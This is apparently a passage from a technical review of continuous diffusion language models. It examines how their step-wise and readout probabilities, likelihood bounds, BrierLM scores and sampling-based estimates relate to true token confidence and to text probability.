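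Deterministic sampling keeps the average of 0.7, because an ideal deterministic sampler reproduces the correct distribution of z at every step. However, the probability at each step is no longer a forecast of how the current run will end. A deterministic run that reaches z = −0.6 at a = 0.6 always ends in B. The 0.43 probability of A is still correct for the data, because 43% of real texts noised to that point would have been A. So even with a perfect model, whether an intermediate probability is a calibrated forecast depends on the sampler.

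The first row of the table shows the right odds, and with an ideal denoiser, recording the first step would give the right odds for the first word after any fixed context. At that step the denoiser sees only noise and the earlier text, so it is predicting the next token in the ordinary sense. This applies to the first position of each of Sigma's 32-token blocks. At the twentieth position, however, the first step averages over every way of filling the nineteen positions before it. This average is much less specific than the probability of the twentieth word given the nineteen words the model went on to write.

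### How real models depart from the ideal

Samplers take finite steps, and the usual ones treat the denoiser's average as the final embedding. In the example, the average at pure noise is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, which is not the embedding of either token. A deterministic sampler that moved there in one step would output A every time. A stochastic sampler that jumped from a = 0 to a = 0.95 using 0.4 as the final embedding, and then chose the more probable token, would output B in about 9% of runs instead of 30%.

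*Sampling from Flow Language Models via Marginal-Conditioned Bridges* (Azangulov and Zhang, 2026) replaces the average with a random draw. At each step, the sampler draws a token for every position from the denoiser's distribution, moves part of the way towards those tokens and then draws again. It needs no retraining and no extra passes through the network. In the example, it would restore B's share to 30% even in that one large jump. Smaller steps also reduce the error of the usual samplers, but require more passes.

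Classifier-free guidance deliberately changes the odds by pushing each prediction away from the one made without the context. Suppose the model's prediction for A and B is 70:30 with the context and 50:50 without it, and the guidance strength is 2. Guidance nominally aims for a distribution with weights of 0.7²/0.5 for A and 0.3²/0.5 for B, or 84% and 16% after rescaling. The ordinary softmax, computed with the context, still gives A a probability of 0.70 at the first step, but more than 70% of runs now end in A, so A's average probability across runs rises over the later steps. Yang and colleagues, who developed Sigma, used a guidance strength of 3 and further sharpening to get its best average scores, so its unguided per-step probabilities don't describe how often its guided runs would choose each word.

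Self-conditioning gives the denoiser an earlier prediction as an extra input. During training, that prediction is computed from the same noisy vectors the denoiser already receives, so it adds no information. During generation, it comes from the previous step, and the softmax is no longer guaranteed to give the probability of each token given the current vectors. Dieleman, in *Continuous diffusion language models*, thinks self-conditioning probably biases the distribution in ways that are hard to understand.

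It may also correct another error, a mismatch between training and the end of generation that Davis, Roos and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models*. In training, nearly all the noisy states at that stage point clearly to one token. In real runs, the denoiser's predictions never become completely certain, so the vectors pass through intermediate regions that training rarely covers, where a small change in the vector can flip the predicted token. They tested this with models that write short Python programs to solve school mathematics problems. Their basic continuous model solved at most 4.42% of the problems, and self-conditioning raised this to 8.34%. Training the model on states more like those in generation raised its score to 16.00% without self-conditioning. A mismatch this large is a good reason not to assume that a trained denoiser's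 late probabilities follow the ideal formula.

The training loss also affects whether the softmax gives true probabilities. *Flow Map Language Models* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) proves for one-hot vectors (one dimension per vocabulary token) what LangFlow's developers showed for their model, that the ideal softmax under cross-entropy gives true probabilities. At intermediate steps, Plaid and Sigma instead use the squared distance between the probability-weighted average embedding and the correct one. As Jiang and colleagues point out, this loss is the same for any two distributions with the same average. For example, if four tokens' embeddings lie at the points of a compass, an even split between "north" and "south" averages to the centre, as does an even split between "east" and "west". If the correct token is "north", both predictions have the same squared error, even though the first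 gives "north" a probability of 50% and the second gives it zero.

Sigma uses only 16 numbers per vector, which leaves much room for such ambiguity. Its training applies cross-entropy to the tokens for only about a tenth of the blocks, and only at the lowest noise level. The loss at intermediate steps does not require sensible token probabilities, though Sigma may well produce them in practice because the network started out as a next-token predictor.

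### Two words that depend on each other

Suppose a text is either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal odds. An autoregressive model that writes "New York" assigns a probability of 0.5 to "New" and 1.0 to "York". Their product, 0.5, is the correct probability of the text, and the two numbers also show that only the first word was uncertain, since it determined the second.

At pure noise, a continuous model's denoiser gives "New" and "Los" 0.5 each at the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each at the second. Each of these probabilities is correct, but multiplying them gives "New York" a probability of 0.25, the same as "New Angeles", which the model would never generate. By the end of the run, both chosen words have probabilities close to 1, so their product is also close to 1. The correct probability for the pair is 0.5, so the product is too low at first and too high at the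 end, and nothing marks when it passes through the correct value.

*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that better training would not fix this flaw, because even exact per-position probabilities have it. Azangulov and Zhang prove that the error from ignoring the dependence exactly equals the information the positions share, given the noisy state. Here the error is one bit, because two separate coin flips carry two bits and the choice between two cities carries one.

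The network can still learn the dependence. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a discrete diffusion model that produced "San York" when it filled in both words at once but valid names when it generated one word at a time. Lee and colleagues point out that continuous models often learn the same per-position probabilities as discrete ones, but use them to compute which direction to move the vectors.

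The one-word formula extends to show how this direction can keep the words consistent. Put "New" and "York" at +1 and "Los" and "Angeles" at −1, and let z₁ and z₂ be the noisy values at the two positions. Then

P("New" | z₁, z₂) = P("York" | z₁, z₂) = sigmoid(2a(z₁ + z₂)/s²)

At a = 0.6, with z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.2, both probabilities are 0.64. On its own, z₂ favours "Angeles", but z₁ outweighs it, so both positions move towards "New York". A log of the run would show the two probabilities rising together, but not whether the words were linked or two unrelated choices happened to go the same way.

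Such links are difficult for real models to learn. *CANDI* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2025) uses the same city to explain why. To learn that "York" follows "New", a model has to see a recognisable "New" nearby during training, and Gaussian noise makes this difficult when the vocabulary is large. When noise stops half of the positions from pointing to their correct token, the correct token still ranks above 99% of the others. Less noise therefore makes the task trivial, while more noise removes the neighbours a model needs to learn the dependence. In Davis and colleagues' experiments, at least 48% of the basic continuous model's programs referred to a variable that did not exist, a typical failure to keep two positions consistent. The lowest rates for two discrete models were 8% and 11%.

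### The argument that vectors represent uncertainty well

Several researchers see the ability to represent uncertainty about individual tokens as a strength of continuous models, and Dieleman lists it among their main advantages. A vector can represent one word as more likely without ruling out others.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion*, argue in more detail that a discrete diffusion model discards everything else in the logits when it samples a token, whereas a continuous model's vector can retain finer distinctions. They prove that, at any fixed time, the distributions a continuous model can produce strictly include those of a discrete model with the same architecture. The proof is about what a network could represent, and they acknowledge that difficulties in training and in decoding vectors into tokens have held continuous models back.

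The argument seems right as a claim about the information available to the model while it generates. In the table, the state at a = 0.6 leans towards B by 57 to 43. A stochastic sampler can still reverse this lean, and other positions can take it into account before anything is final. A masked model would have either a blank or a finished word at that position.

But this lean differs from the model's confidence in the word. Another run of the same model on the same prompt might reach z = +0.6 at the same step, where P(A | z) is 0.88 instead of 0.43. The two runs differ only in their noise. The vector represents how far this particular choice has progressed. The 70:30 preference comes from the weights and the prompt. The vector loses any sign of uncertainty as it approaches a token, which is necessary for readable text.

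A user who receives the finished text gets no record of the uncertainty that the vectors carried. Zhou and colleagues touch on this when they compare the spaces in which a model can generate. They call calibration natural where the vectors are probability distributions over the vocabulary, but note that in embedding spaces it "requires decoder".

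## What does the final step from vectors to tokens reveal?

Every continuous model ends with a readout, which maps the finished vectors to tokens. Its probabilities mostly show how clearly each vector identifies a token. This is still useful because low probabilities can reveal defective generated vectors.

### Three kinds of readout

The simplest readout picks the token whose embedding is nearest to the finished vector. Davis and colleagues measure nearness by the squared distance ‖e_v − z‖², where z is the finished vector and e_v is the embedding of token v. This needs no training, but it works only if the generated vectors are close to the entries of a fixed embedding table.

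A linear classifier learns its own weights instead. At each position, it computes

logits = W z + b

where W has one row per token and b has one constant per token. (Nearest-embedding lookup is the special case in which row v is e_v and its constant is −‖e_v‖²/2.) The classifier treats each position separately, so a clear vector at one position can't help it with an unclear vector at the next.

A contextual decoder takes the whole sequence of vectors as input. ELF's final "decode" pass does this, since every position can attend to every other. *CoDAR* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate autoregressive transformer that generates the tokens from left to right, attending at each step to all the finished vectors and the tokens generated so far.

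With any of these readouts, the margin is the logit of the best token minus the logit of the second-best. If the top logits are 9 and 7, the margin is 2. A margin near zero means a small change in the logits could have made the readout pick another token. Margins from different models are not comparable, because doubling all the logits doubles every margin without changing which tokens are picked.

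A large margin also doesn't guarantee that the token will stay the same if the vector changes slightly. Du and Ma shifted the final vectors of ELF-B, the smallest ELF model. Random noise about as large as the vectors' own variation changed fewer than 2% of the tokens, but a shift of the same size along the single direction in which the vectors varied second most changed 56%. In the next larger model, ELF-M, a shift along the direction of greatest variation changed 98.5%. That direction mainly separates punctuation from other tokens, so moving every vector along it affects many token choices at once.

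### Why context helps

Shen and colleagues think a weak readout is a main reason why continuous models have lagged behind discrete ones. To test this, they trained a linear classifier and a contextual decoder to recover a text's original tokens from its vectors. With 64 numbers per vector, the linear classifier recovered 15.4% of the tokens and the contextual decoder recovered 84.1%. With 768 numbers per vector, they recovered 29.7% and 91.5%.

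They also derived how much a readout loses by working position by position. Let Y be the tokens and X the vectors, and let H(Y | X) be the entropy that remains in the tokens once the vectors are known. The best possible position-by-position readout then has a higher expected loss than the best readout of the whole sequence, by

Σ_i H(Y_i | X_i) − H(Y | X)

This gap has two parts, which the earlier choice between "New York" and "Los Angeles" can illustrate. Suppose the first vector is a blur between "New" and "Los", while the second clearly stands for "York". A readout that uses only the first vector has one bit of uncertainty about the first word, while a readout that uses both vectors has none. If both vectors are blurs, using both doesn't reduce the uncertainty at either position. To get a matching pair, a readout then has to pick one word and choose the other based on it.

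CoDAR's decoder can do that. ELF's readout takes all the vectors as input but picks all the tokens at once, so it could resolve the single blur but might turn the double blur into "New Angeles". ELF therefore depends on its denoiser to produce vectors that are already consistent with each other.

Part of the contextual decoder's lead in the recovery test probably comes from ordinary language modelling, since a transformer can predict many tokens from the preceding words without using the vectors. A strong decoder can even produce predictable text from vectors that contain no message. Shen and colleagues gave their decoder random Gaussian vectors and measured the perplexity of the resulting text under GPT-2 Large, where lower values mean more predictable text. The text from noise scored 14.24, lower than the 16.75 of real text, but it was extremely repetitive, with a diversity score of 0.038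 against 0.219.

Larger vectors are easier to decode into tokens but harder to generate. When Shen and colleagues increased the vector size from 64 to 768, the decoder recovered more tokens from the vectors of real text, but the perplexity of the text CoDAR generated rose from 165 to 523.

### Simple readouts for ELF and AURORA

ELF hardly seems to need its contextual readout. Du and Ma generated vectors with ELF and trained linear classifiers to predict the tokens its decoder chose. On 512 newly generated texts, the classifiers matched 97.17% of the decoder's tokens. The same experiment on AURORA, a separately developed model with its own text autoencoder and a six-layer decoder, gave 95.74%.

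Even an untrained lookup matched about 93% of ELF's tokens. It used the token table of T5, the pretrained encoder that supplies ELF's vectors, and picked the token at the smallest angle to each vector. When Du and Ma used straight-line distance instead, agreement fell to 3%, so the direction of ELF's final vectors identifies the tokens. The two measures can easily disagree. For example, a vector at (3, 0.3) points exactly towards a token at (10, 1) but is closer in a straight line to one at (0, 1).

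At 97.17% agreement, about 29 tokens differ in a text of 1,024. These differences raised perplexity from 24.7 with ELF's own decoder to about 26.3 with the classifiers. In an earlier fit with more training data, 92% of the disagreements were among the fifth of tokens with the lowest margins under ELF's decoder, and numbers and rare tokens were about four times as likely as the average token to differ.

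Low confidence is therefore a good way to find the disagreements. In another fit, Du and Ma replaced the 5% of tokens where the linear classifier had the smallest margins with the choices of ELF's decoder. This covered 95% of the disagreements and reduced the perplexity from 24.82 to 23.85, close to the 23.65 of full decoding. They chose the cut-off using the same texts they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

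However, the margin is a poor guide to which disagreements matter. In a separate experiment, Du and Ma corrected exactly half of the disagreements in each text and varied only the order of priority. Every version of a text then agreed equally well with the original decoder. The table shows how much each order improved the average log-probability per token under GPT-2 Large, compared with correcting a random half:

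| Corrected first | ELF | AURORA |
|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | +0.0096 | +0.0112 |
| Tokens with low margins under the model's own decoder | −0.0181 | −0.0129 |

The effects are small, at about 1% to 2% of perplexity, but a second scoring model gave the same order for both systems. Correcting numbers first had no clear effect. Low-margin corrections probably help least because the original decoder's top choices were nearly tied there, so the classifier's alternative was almost as good. A later test on news summaries fits this explanation, since correcting high-margin disagreements first did better than correcting in random order or starting with rare tokens. Du and Ma do not conclude that rarity itself makes an error harmful, because rare and common tokens also differ in their margins.

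Despite the high agreement, ELF's decoder also uses context. In 384 generated texts, Du and Ma held eight vectors fixed and disturbed the others with material from different texts. The linear classifier's choices at the eight fixed positions could not change. ELF's decoder changed its choices at 1.07% of these positions in ELF-B, 2.44% in ELF-M and 2.25% in a version of ELF distilled to use fewer steps. Anyone who wants to reproduce ELF's confidence in a word therefore has to save the vectors for the whole text.

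### Why the figures for linear readouts differ so much

A linear classifier recovered at most 30% of tokens in CoDAR's experiment and 97% in ELF's, but the two experiments measured different things. Shen and colleagues compared the classifier's output with the true tokens of existing texts. Du and Ma compared it with what ELF's own decoder chose for generated vectors, which have no true tokens. The 97% therefore includes any cases where the classifier and the decoder chose the same unsuitable word.

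ELF's and CoDAR's vectors also differ. By the end of a run, ELF's denoiser has used the context of the whole text many times, so the classifier only has to identify the tokens from the result. Hu and colleagues also train the same network to predict tokens from corrupted vectors, which may help it produce vectors that are easy to decode. T5's vectors are easy to decode in any case. When Du and Ma re-encoded generated texts, ELF's decoder recovered 99.996% of the tokens. CoDAR takes its vectors from Qwen3-Embedding, a model built to represent the meaning of whole texts for tasks such as search, so there is less reason for its vectors to keep each token easy to identify. The number of dimensions can't explain the difference, because ELF's vectors have 512 and CoDAR's classifier did badly even with 768.

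Du and Ma obtained much lower figures for other models. For LangFlow, a linear classifier matched 63% of the model's own choices, and 74% after training on eight times as many tokens. A direct lookup in LangFlow's embedding table matched 90%, which is unsurprising because the model's readout has a built-in connection from each vector to that table. For CALM, where one vector stands for four tokens, a linear classifier reached only about 44%, though it was still improving when training stopped. A simple readout can therefore score low because it was trained too little. A high score on one model is also little evidence that a simple readout will work as well on another.

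### Vectors that match no word

A readout must output some token even if the vector it receives doesn't resemble the encoding of any plausible word. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Distilling Text Embeddings for Better Diffusibility*, measured how often this happens. They trained ELF-B on vectors from T5Gemma-2, a newer Google encoder, and generated 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each in 32 steps.

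When the vectors came from real text, the readout gave its top token a probability of at least 0.98. Zhang and colleagues called a generated position uncertain if the top probability was below 0.6. At each uncertain position, they took the readout's most probable tokens as candidates. They put each candidate into the finished text and encoded the text again to find where the vector would have been if the model had generated that candidate cleanly. They called a generated vector invalid if its distance from every candidate's vector was more than 0.91 times the median distance between a real vector and its nearest neighbour.

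| Average per 1,024 tokens | T5Gemma-2 encoder | Distilled encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain positions | 142 | 42 |
| Uncertain and invalid | 109 | 12 |
| Uncertain but near a candidate | 33 | 30 |

With the original encoder, 14% of positions were uncertain, and about three quarters of those were invalid. The median top probability was 0.48 for uncertain vectors near a candidate and 0.23 for those further away. In the samples Zhang and colleagues show, the uncertain positions coincide with grammatical mistakes.

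Zhang and colleagues attribute the invalid vectors to how far apart T5Gemma-2 places alternative words. The denoiser moves toward an average of the plausible candidates, so if they are far apart and the steps are too coarse, it can stop in the empty space between them. Errors elsewhere in the text seem to make this worse. When they replaced 10% of the surrounding tokens in real text, the typical distance between a word and its best alternative grew from 0.96 to 1.19 units.

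To fix this, they trained a second encoder to reproduce the probabilities that T5Gemma-2's decoder gives to all the plausible tokens at a position, instead of only the correct one. This brought alternative words closer together. As the last row of the table shows, it removed most of the invalid vectors but left nearly as many uncertain ones near a candidate. It also reduced the encoder's ability to discriminate, lowering its accuracy at classifying film reviews by sentiment from 89.4% to 78.1%.

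These error rates are probably higher than in normal use, because Zhang and colleagues chose 32 steps to make the problem easy to see and used 64 to 512 for their main results. But they checked distances only where the readout was uncertain, so nobody knows how many invalid vectors it turned into a wrong word with high confidence.

### What readout confidence can flag

Low readout confidence is a fairly good sign that something is wrong with a vector. The vector may be malformed, with no plausible word nearby, or ambiguous, with several words that fit about equally well. The re-encoding test can distinguish these cases, but probabilities alone don't do so reliably. The low confidence also seems to come from the vectors rather than from a quirk of one readout. When Zhang and colleagues ran T5Gemma-2's original decoder on the generated texts, its entropy tended to be higher at the same positions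 as the readout's, with a correlation of 0.72.

The least certain tokens are more useful than the average for predicting a text's perplexity. Du and Ma tried to predict the perplexity of 128 ELF texts from signals recorded during generation, and these signals explained 6% of the variation. Adding the 10th-percentile token margin raised this to 18%, while adding the mean margin didn't help.

This is harder to turn into a useful safeguard. Du and Ma generated a second text whenever that low-end margin fell below a threshold, and had a separate language model pick the better of the two. Perplexity improved from 24.0 to 21.8, but a single longer run with the same amount of denoising averaged 20.4. The threshold was also unstable. They set it to flag half of all texts, but it flagged between 27% and 65% in four new batches.

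High readout confidence is much less informative, because almost every token gets it. In Du and Ma's recordings of ELF, the average entropy of the readout fell from 6.18 nats at the first step to 0.018 at the last. For comparison, GPT-2 Large, which predicts each of ELF's tokens from the preceding text, assigns them an average negative log-probability of 3.2 nats (a perplexity of 24.7). Raising the temperature of ELF's readout from 0.4 to 1.5 changed fewer than 1% of the tokens, so almost all of them were already determined by that point.

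CoDAR's decoder determines more of the wording. Raising its temperature from 0 to 1 increased the diversity score from 0.17 to 0.48. Its token probabilities therefore reflect some uncertainty about wording, but only what remains after the diffusion process has produced a particular set of vectors.

High confidence also does not show that a statement is true. A readout learns to recover whatever text the encoder received, so a clean encoding of "The capital of Australia is Sydney" should be as easy to decode as a clean encoding of the correct sentence. If a model generated the false sentence in one run and the true one in the next, the readout could assign nearly full confidence to every word in both.

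## Can the probability of a text still be computed?

An autoregressive model can compute the exact probability of a finished text in one pass. Among continuous models, Plaid and Sigma give an upper bound on the negative log-probability, models with a deterministic sampler allow a more direct calculation that takes a lot of compute, and CALM provides only samples.

### A limit from the training loss

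A diffusion model can reach the same text along countless paths of noisy vectors, and the probability of the text is the total over all of them. Nobody can add up every path, so Plaid's method starts from the text instead. It adds noise to the text's embeddings and measures how well the model's own steps would undo that noise. Yang and colleagues give the full derivation for RePlaid, their rebuilt version of Plaid. It relies on Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The result is a limit with three terms:

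−log p(x) ≤ prior + reconstruction + denoising

The prior term compares the text's vectors at the highest noise level with the pure Gaussian noise from which generation starts. It is close to zero if the noise has drowned the text. The reconstruction term is the negative log-probability that the final softmax gives to the correct tokens at the lowest noise level. This is also small, because the softmax is nearly certain by then. The denoising term is

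½ ∫ E‖e_hat(z) − e‖² dr

where e stands for the true embeddings, e_hat(z) for the denoiser's prediction from the noisy vectors z, and r for the signal-to-noise ratio a²/s². E is an average over the random noise.

The model's preferences between words appear mainly in the denoising term. In the earlier one-word example, A has a probability of 0.7 and an embedding of +1, while B has a probability of 0.3 and an embedding of −1. At pure noise, an ideal denoiser predicts 0.4, so the squared error is 0.36 if the word is A and 1.96 if it is B. Over all noise levels, the term comes to 0.357 for A and 1.204 for B. These are exactly −ln 0.7 and −ln 0.3, so with a perfect denoiser the bound equals the true negative log-probability.

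The squared error is a sum over positions, but the denoiser predicts each word from noisy versions of all the words, including later words and the word itself. A position's share of the error is therefore not the negative log-probability of that word given the words before it. Suppose again that a text is either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal odds. A perfect model's total for "New York" is ln 2, or 0.693, which is the correct negative log-probability. By symmetry, each position contributes half of this, 0.347, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71 for each word. An autoregressive model would assign 0.5 to "New" and 1 to "York".

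For Sigma, Yang and colleagues apply the chain rule between blocks of 32 tokens and the three-term limit within each block, conditioned on the finished text before that block. A high value for a block can therefore be used to locate a doubtful passage, but not a particular word. Sigma's separate next-token stream has exact token probabilities, but they apply to that stream's predictions, not to the diffusion process.

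Papers usually report the limit as a perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 22 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 22 equally likely tokens. On OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, RePlaid reached a limit of 22.1. MDLM, a masked discrete model of similar size, reached 23.2, and an autoregressive model had an exact perplexity of 17.5.

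The perplexities of 22.1 for RePlaid and 23.2 for MDLM are upper limits. The true values may be lower, so these figures do not prove which model is better. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, point out that the gap between such a limit and the true value depends on the model's design, and that researchers generally cannot compute it. They therefore consider comparisons between different designs unreliable. Large differences within one design are easier to trust. For example, when Yang and colleagues froze RePlaid's embeddings at random values, the limit rose from 22.1 to 39.4.

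The limit also describes a slightly different procedure from the one that generates the text. Yang and colleagues show that the limit stays valid with self-conditioning as used in training, but during generation, self-conditioning uses an earlier prediction. Guidance moves the output even further from the distribution that the limit describes.

### Running the flow backwards

A deterministic sampler turns each starting noise vector into one finished vector, and solving the same equation in reverse maps a text's vectors back to noise. The density of Gaussian noise is easy to compute, but it must then be corrected for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the path. If a small region doubles in width in each of two dimensions on the way from text to noise, its area grows fourfold, so the density at the text end is four times the density at the noise end.

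The divergence, written ∇·v, is the rate of this stretching. It adds up how fast each coordinate of the velocity v changes as the same coordinate of z changes. With v pointing from text to noise, the change-of-variables formula is

log p(z_text) = log p(z_noise) + ∫ ∇·v dt

In the two-dimensional example, the integral is ln 4, or 1.39.

LangFlow's vectors have 768 dimensions for each of 1,024 tokens, so the divergence has 786,432 terms. Chen and colleagues estimate their sum with Hutchinson's method. The divergence is the sum of the diagonal of J, the matrix of derivatives of each velocity coordinate with respect to each coordinate of z. In its usual form, the method draws a random vector ξ of +1s and −1s and computes ξᵀJξ, which takes a single derivative calculation. For example, if J has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 5), its diagonal adds up to 6. The vector (1, 1) gives 11 and (1, −1) gives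 1, which average to 6 because the off-diagonal entries cancel.

The calculation still takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues use a solver with 128 steps, and this type of solver runs the network twice per step. That makes about 256 passes, each with a derivative calculation.

The result is a density over vectors, which is not yet a probability of tokens. Suppose that the finished vectors for B in the one-word example are spread around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The density at −1 is then about 12, although B has a probability of only 0.3. To convert one into the other, researchers draw vectors from a narrow distribution q(z | x) around the text's embeddings and use

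p(x) = E_q[ p(z) · p(x | z) / q(z | x) ]

Here p(x | z) is the probability the readout gives the text x, given z. At z = −1, q has a density of about 40 and p(x | z) is almost 1, so the ratio is 12/40, or 0.3.

Chen and colleagues average the logarithm of this ratio, which again gives an upper limit on the negative log-probability. Yang and colleagues describe a tighter limit for RePlaid, computed by averaging the ratios from several draws before taking the logarithm. This limit converges to the exact value as the number of draws grows, but each draw requires its own backward run. Yang and colleagues used it only to check their three-term results.

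LangFlow's perplexity depends heavily on a detail of the calculation. The table also includes results for LM1B, a set of shuffled news sentences:

| Method | LM1B | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, without changes through self-conditioning | 30.0 | 24.6 |
| Flow, with changes through self-conditioning | 45.3 | 33.3 |
| Three-term limit for stochastic sampling | 44.2 | 32.2 |

A small change in z affects LangFlow's denoiser both directly and through the previous prediction, which also depends on z. The first row leaves out the indirect effect. The change-of-variables formula requires the total change, so it supports the figures in the second row rather than those in the first. The three-term limit is close to the second-row figures.

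This matters for LangFlow's claim to rival discrete models. A perplexity of 24.6 on OpenWebText would put it between MDLM and Duo, a discrete model that uses random tokens and whose limit is 25.2. At 33.3, it is behind all five discrete models in the comparison. *Continuous Diffusion Rivals Discrete in Language Modeling*, the developers' earlier blog post, gives only the lower figures. Chen and colleagues also used the first method to test LangFlow on seven unfamiliar datasets. It beat an autoregressive model on four of them, but the method makes that result doubtful too.

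### When a model offers only samples

CALM has no chain of denoising steps to bound, and nothing in its design makes it invertible, so neither of the calculations above applies. Shao and colleagues instead evaluate CALM with the Brier score, a measure of forecasts from 1950. In their version, a higher score is better. For a predicted distribution P and an actual outcome y, it is

Brier(P, y) = 2P(y) − Σ_x P(x)²

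Samples are enough to estimate both parts. A random draw from the model equals y with probability P(y). Write I(…) for 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. With two independent draws, x1 and x2, the sum I(x1 = y) + I(x2 = y) then has an average of 2P(y). The probability that both draws give a particular outcome x is P(x)², so they coincide with probability Σ_x P(x)². The estimator is therefore

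I(x1 = y) + I(x2 = y) − I(x1 = x2)

| Two draws | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both equal y | 1 + 1 − 1 | 1 |
| Only one equals y | 1 + 0 − 0 | 1 |
| Neither equals y, but they equal each other | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 |
| Neither equals y, and they differ | 0 + 0 − 0 | 0 |

Repeating a correct answer adds nothing to the score and repeating a wrong one subtracts a point, which removes the reward for overconfidence. Suppose the next word is A in 70% of cases and B in 30%. A model that predicts these odds has an average score of 0.58, while a model that always outputs A scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the score were P(y) alone, the overconfident model would score higher, at 0.70 against 0.58. In general, if Q is the true distribution, the average Brier score is Σ Q(x)² − Σ (P(x) − Q(x))², which is highest only when P equals Q.

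To test CALM, Shao and colleagues give it real text, draw two continuations at each point and compare them with the actual one. They score sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, treating each sequence as a single outcome. BrierLM is the geometric mean of the four scores, multiplied by 100. They checked the metric on ordinary autoregressive models, for which they could also compute the cross-entropy loss. Across different models and stages of training, BrierLM and the loss had a Pearson correlation of −0.966 and a Spearman rank correlation of −0.991. The correlations are negative because better models have a higher BrierLM and a lower loss.

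These correlations are good evidence that BrierLM can compare models, at least those that differ clearly in quality. Shao and colleagues also recommend it for diffusion models, since it avoids bounds whose distance from the true value is unknown. They also use matches between samples to control CALM's temperature.

### Scores from another model

Generative perplexity is the perplexity that a second language model, usually GPT-2 Large, assigns to generated text. It requires only samples and takes little compute. But it measures how predictable the text is to GPT-2, which, as Dieleman notes in *Continuous diffusion language models*, biases the evaluation towards GPT-2's strengths and weaknesses. Generative perplexity also doesn't measure the generator's confidence, because GPT-2 gives a word the same score whether the generator would choose it in every run or in one run out of ten.

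Using a different judge solves only part of the problem. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) repeated its evaluations with two Qwen2.5 models, and most of the ranking stayed the same. The rankings therefore don't seem to be a quirk of GPT-2, but a model can still improve its score by producing less varied text. Pynadath and colleagues show why with the formula

generative perplexity = exp(KL + H)

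where KL measures how far the generator's distribution is from the judge's, and H is the generator's entropy per token. If H falls by 0.3 while KL stays the same, the score improves by 26%, although the generator is no closer to the judge's distribution.

LangFlow shows that this score can diverge widely from likelihood. With stochastic sampling at a temperature of 0.9, its generative perplexity on OpenWebText was 23.8, much better than an autoregressive model's 35.9. Yet on real text, the autoregressive model had a perplexity of 17.5, while LangFlow's had an upper bound of 32.2. In extreme cases, unreadable text scores better than readable text. *UNIFUSION* (2026) reports a score of 60.0 for SEDD, a discrete model whose sample was mostly a string of times and stray letters, and 97.8 for its own model, which produced readable sentences.

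Many papers therefore also report unigram entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses its different tokens. It catches heavy repetition but ignores word order, so shuffling a text doesn't change it. Generative perplexity and unigram entropy can still mislead when used together. Pynadath and colleagues reversed the ranking of MDLM, Duo and their own model, CANDI, by varying the temperature between 0.875 and 1. They recommend testing each model at many temperatures and comparing the resulting curves. Duo did best when they matched the entropy of real text, but CANDI did best when they matched its perplexity. Dieleman cites Franca and Tong, who argue against using generative perplexity even when the entropies match.

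RePlaid's results suggest also checking MAUVE, a score that compares a set of generated texts with a set of real ones. With self-conditioning, RePlaid's generative perplexity fell to about 21 at 1,024 steps, but its MAUVE score got worse at 512 and 1,024 steps. Yang and colleagues attribute this to self-conditioning, which makes the model more confident and its output less varied with every step.

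### Single answers and single words

A limit that is good enough to compare models may still rank two answers in the wrong order. Suppose the upper limits on the negative log-probabilities of two answers to the same question are 40 and 42. If the slack is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, the true values are 39 and 38, so the second answer is more probable. Similar answers may well have similar slack, which would make the ranking useful in practice, but this isn't guaranteed. The flow calculation with many draws avoids this problem but needs hundreds of passes per draw.

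Both methods can also test a single word by replacing it and scoring the text again. The ratio of the two versions' probabilities gives the odds between the two words, given the rest of the text. If the version with "Canberra" has a negative log-probability 2 lower than the version with "Sydney", the odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of "Canberra". Unlike a next-token probability, these odds take the later words into account. Testing five alternatives at each of 100 positions would require 500 more calculations, or about 128,000 passes with LangFlow's solver.

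CALM is poorly suited to ranking long answers by probability. A 40-token answer takes ten vectors, and an evaluator could estimate its probability by counting how often repeated draws reproduce each group of four tokens. But a group with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears on average once in about 10,000 draws, and if any group never appears, the estimate for the whole answer is zero.

Finding an uncertain word is easier, at least when it is the first in a group. Repeated draws after the same preceding text agree more often where the model's confidence is higher. The share of draws that begin with a given token directly estimates that token's next-token probability. With 100 draws, an estimate of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05. The extra draws take fairly little compute because the transformer processes the preceding text only once, and the output network that produces each vector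 has only about 10% of the model's parameters.

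## How can confidence be estimated without direct token probabilities?

The most direct substitute for a token probability is to run the model repeatedly on the same question and count how often it gives each answer. This requires no access to the model's internals. Other methods use evidence from a single run, the network's internal activations, or the confidence stated in the model's output. Nearly all tests of these methods used autoregressive or discrete diffusion models, so they provide only indirect evidence about continuous ones.

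### Agreement between repeated answers

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital 20 times, each time from fresh noise, and gives "Canberra" 14 times, "Sydney" 4 times and "Melbourne" twice. The estimated probability of "Canberra" is 14/20, or 0.70. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.85. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

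Estimating the probability of a rare answer takes far more runs. An answer with a probability of 1% has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 runs, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating its probability with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 9,900 runs.

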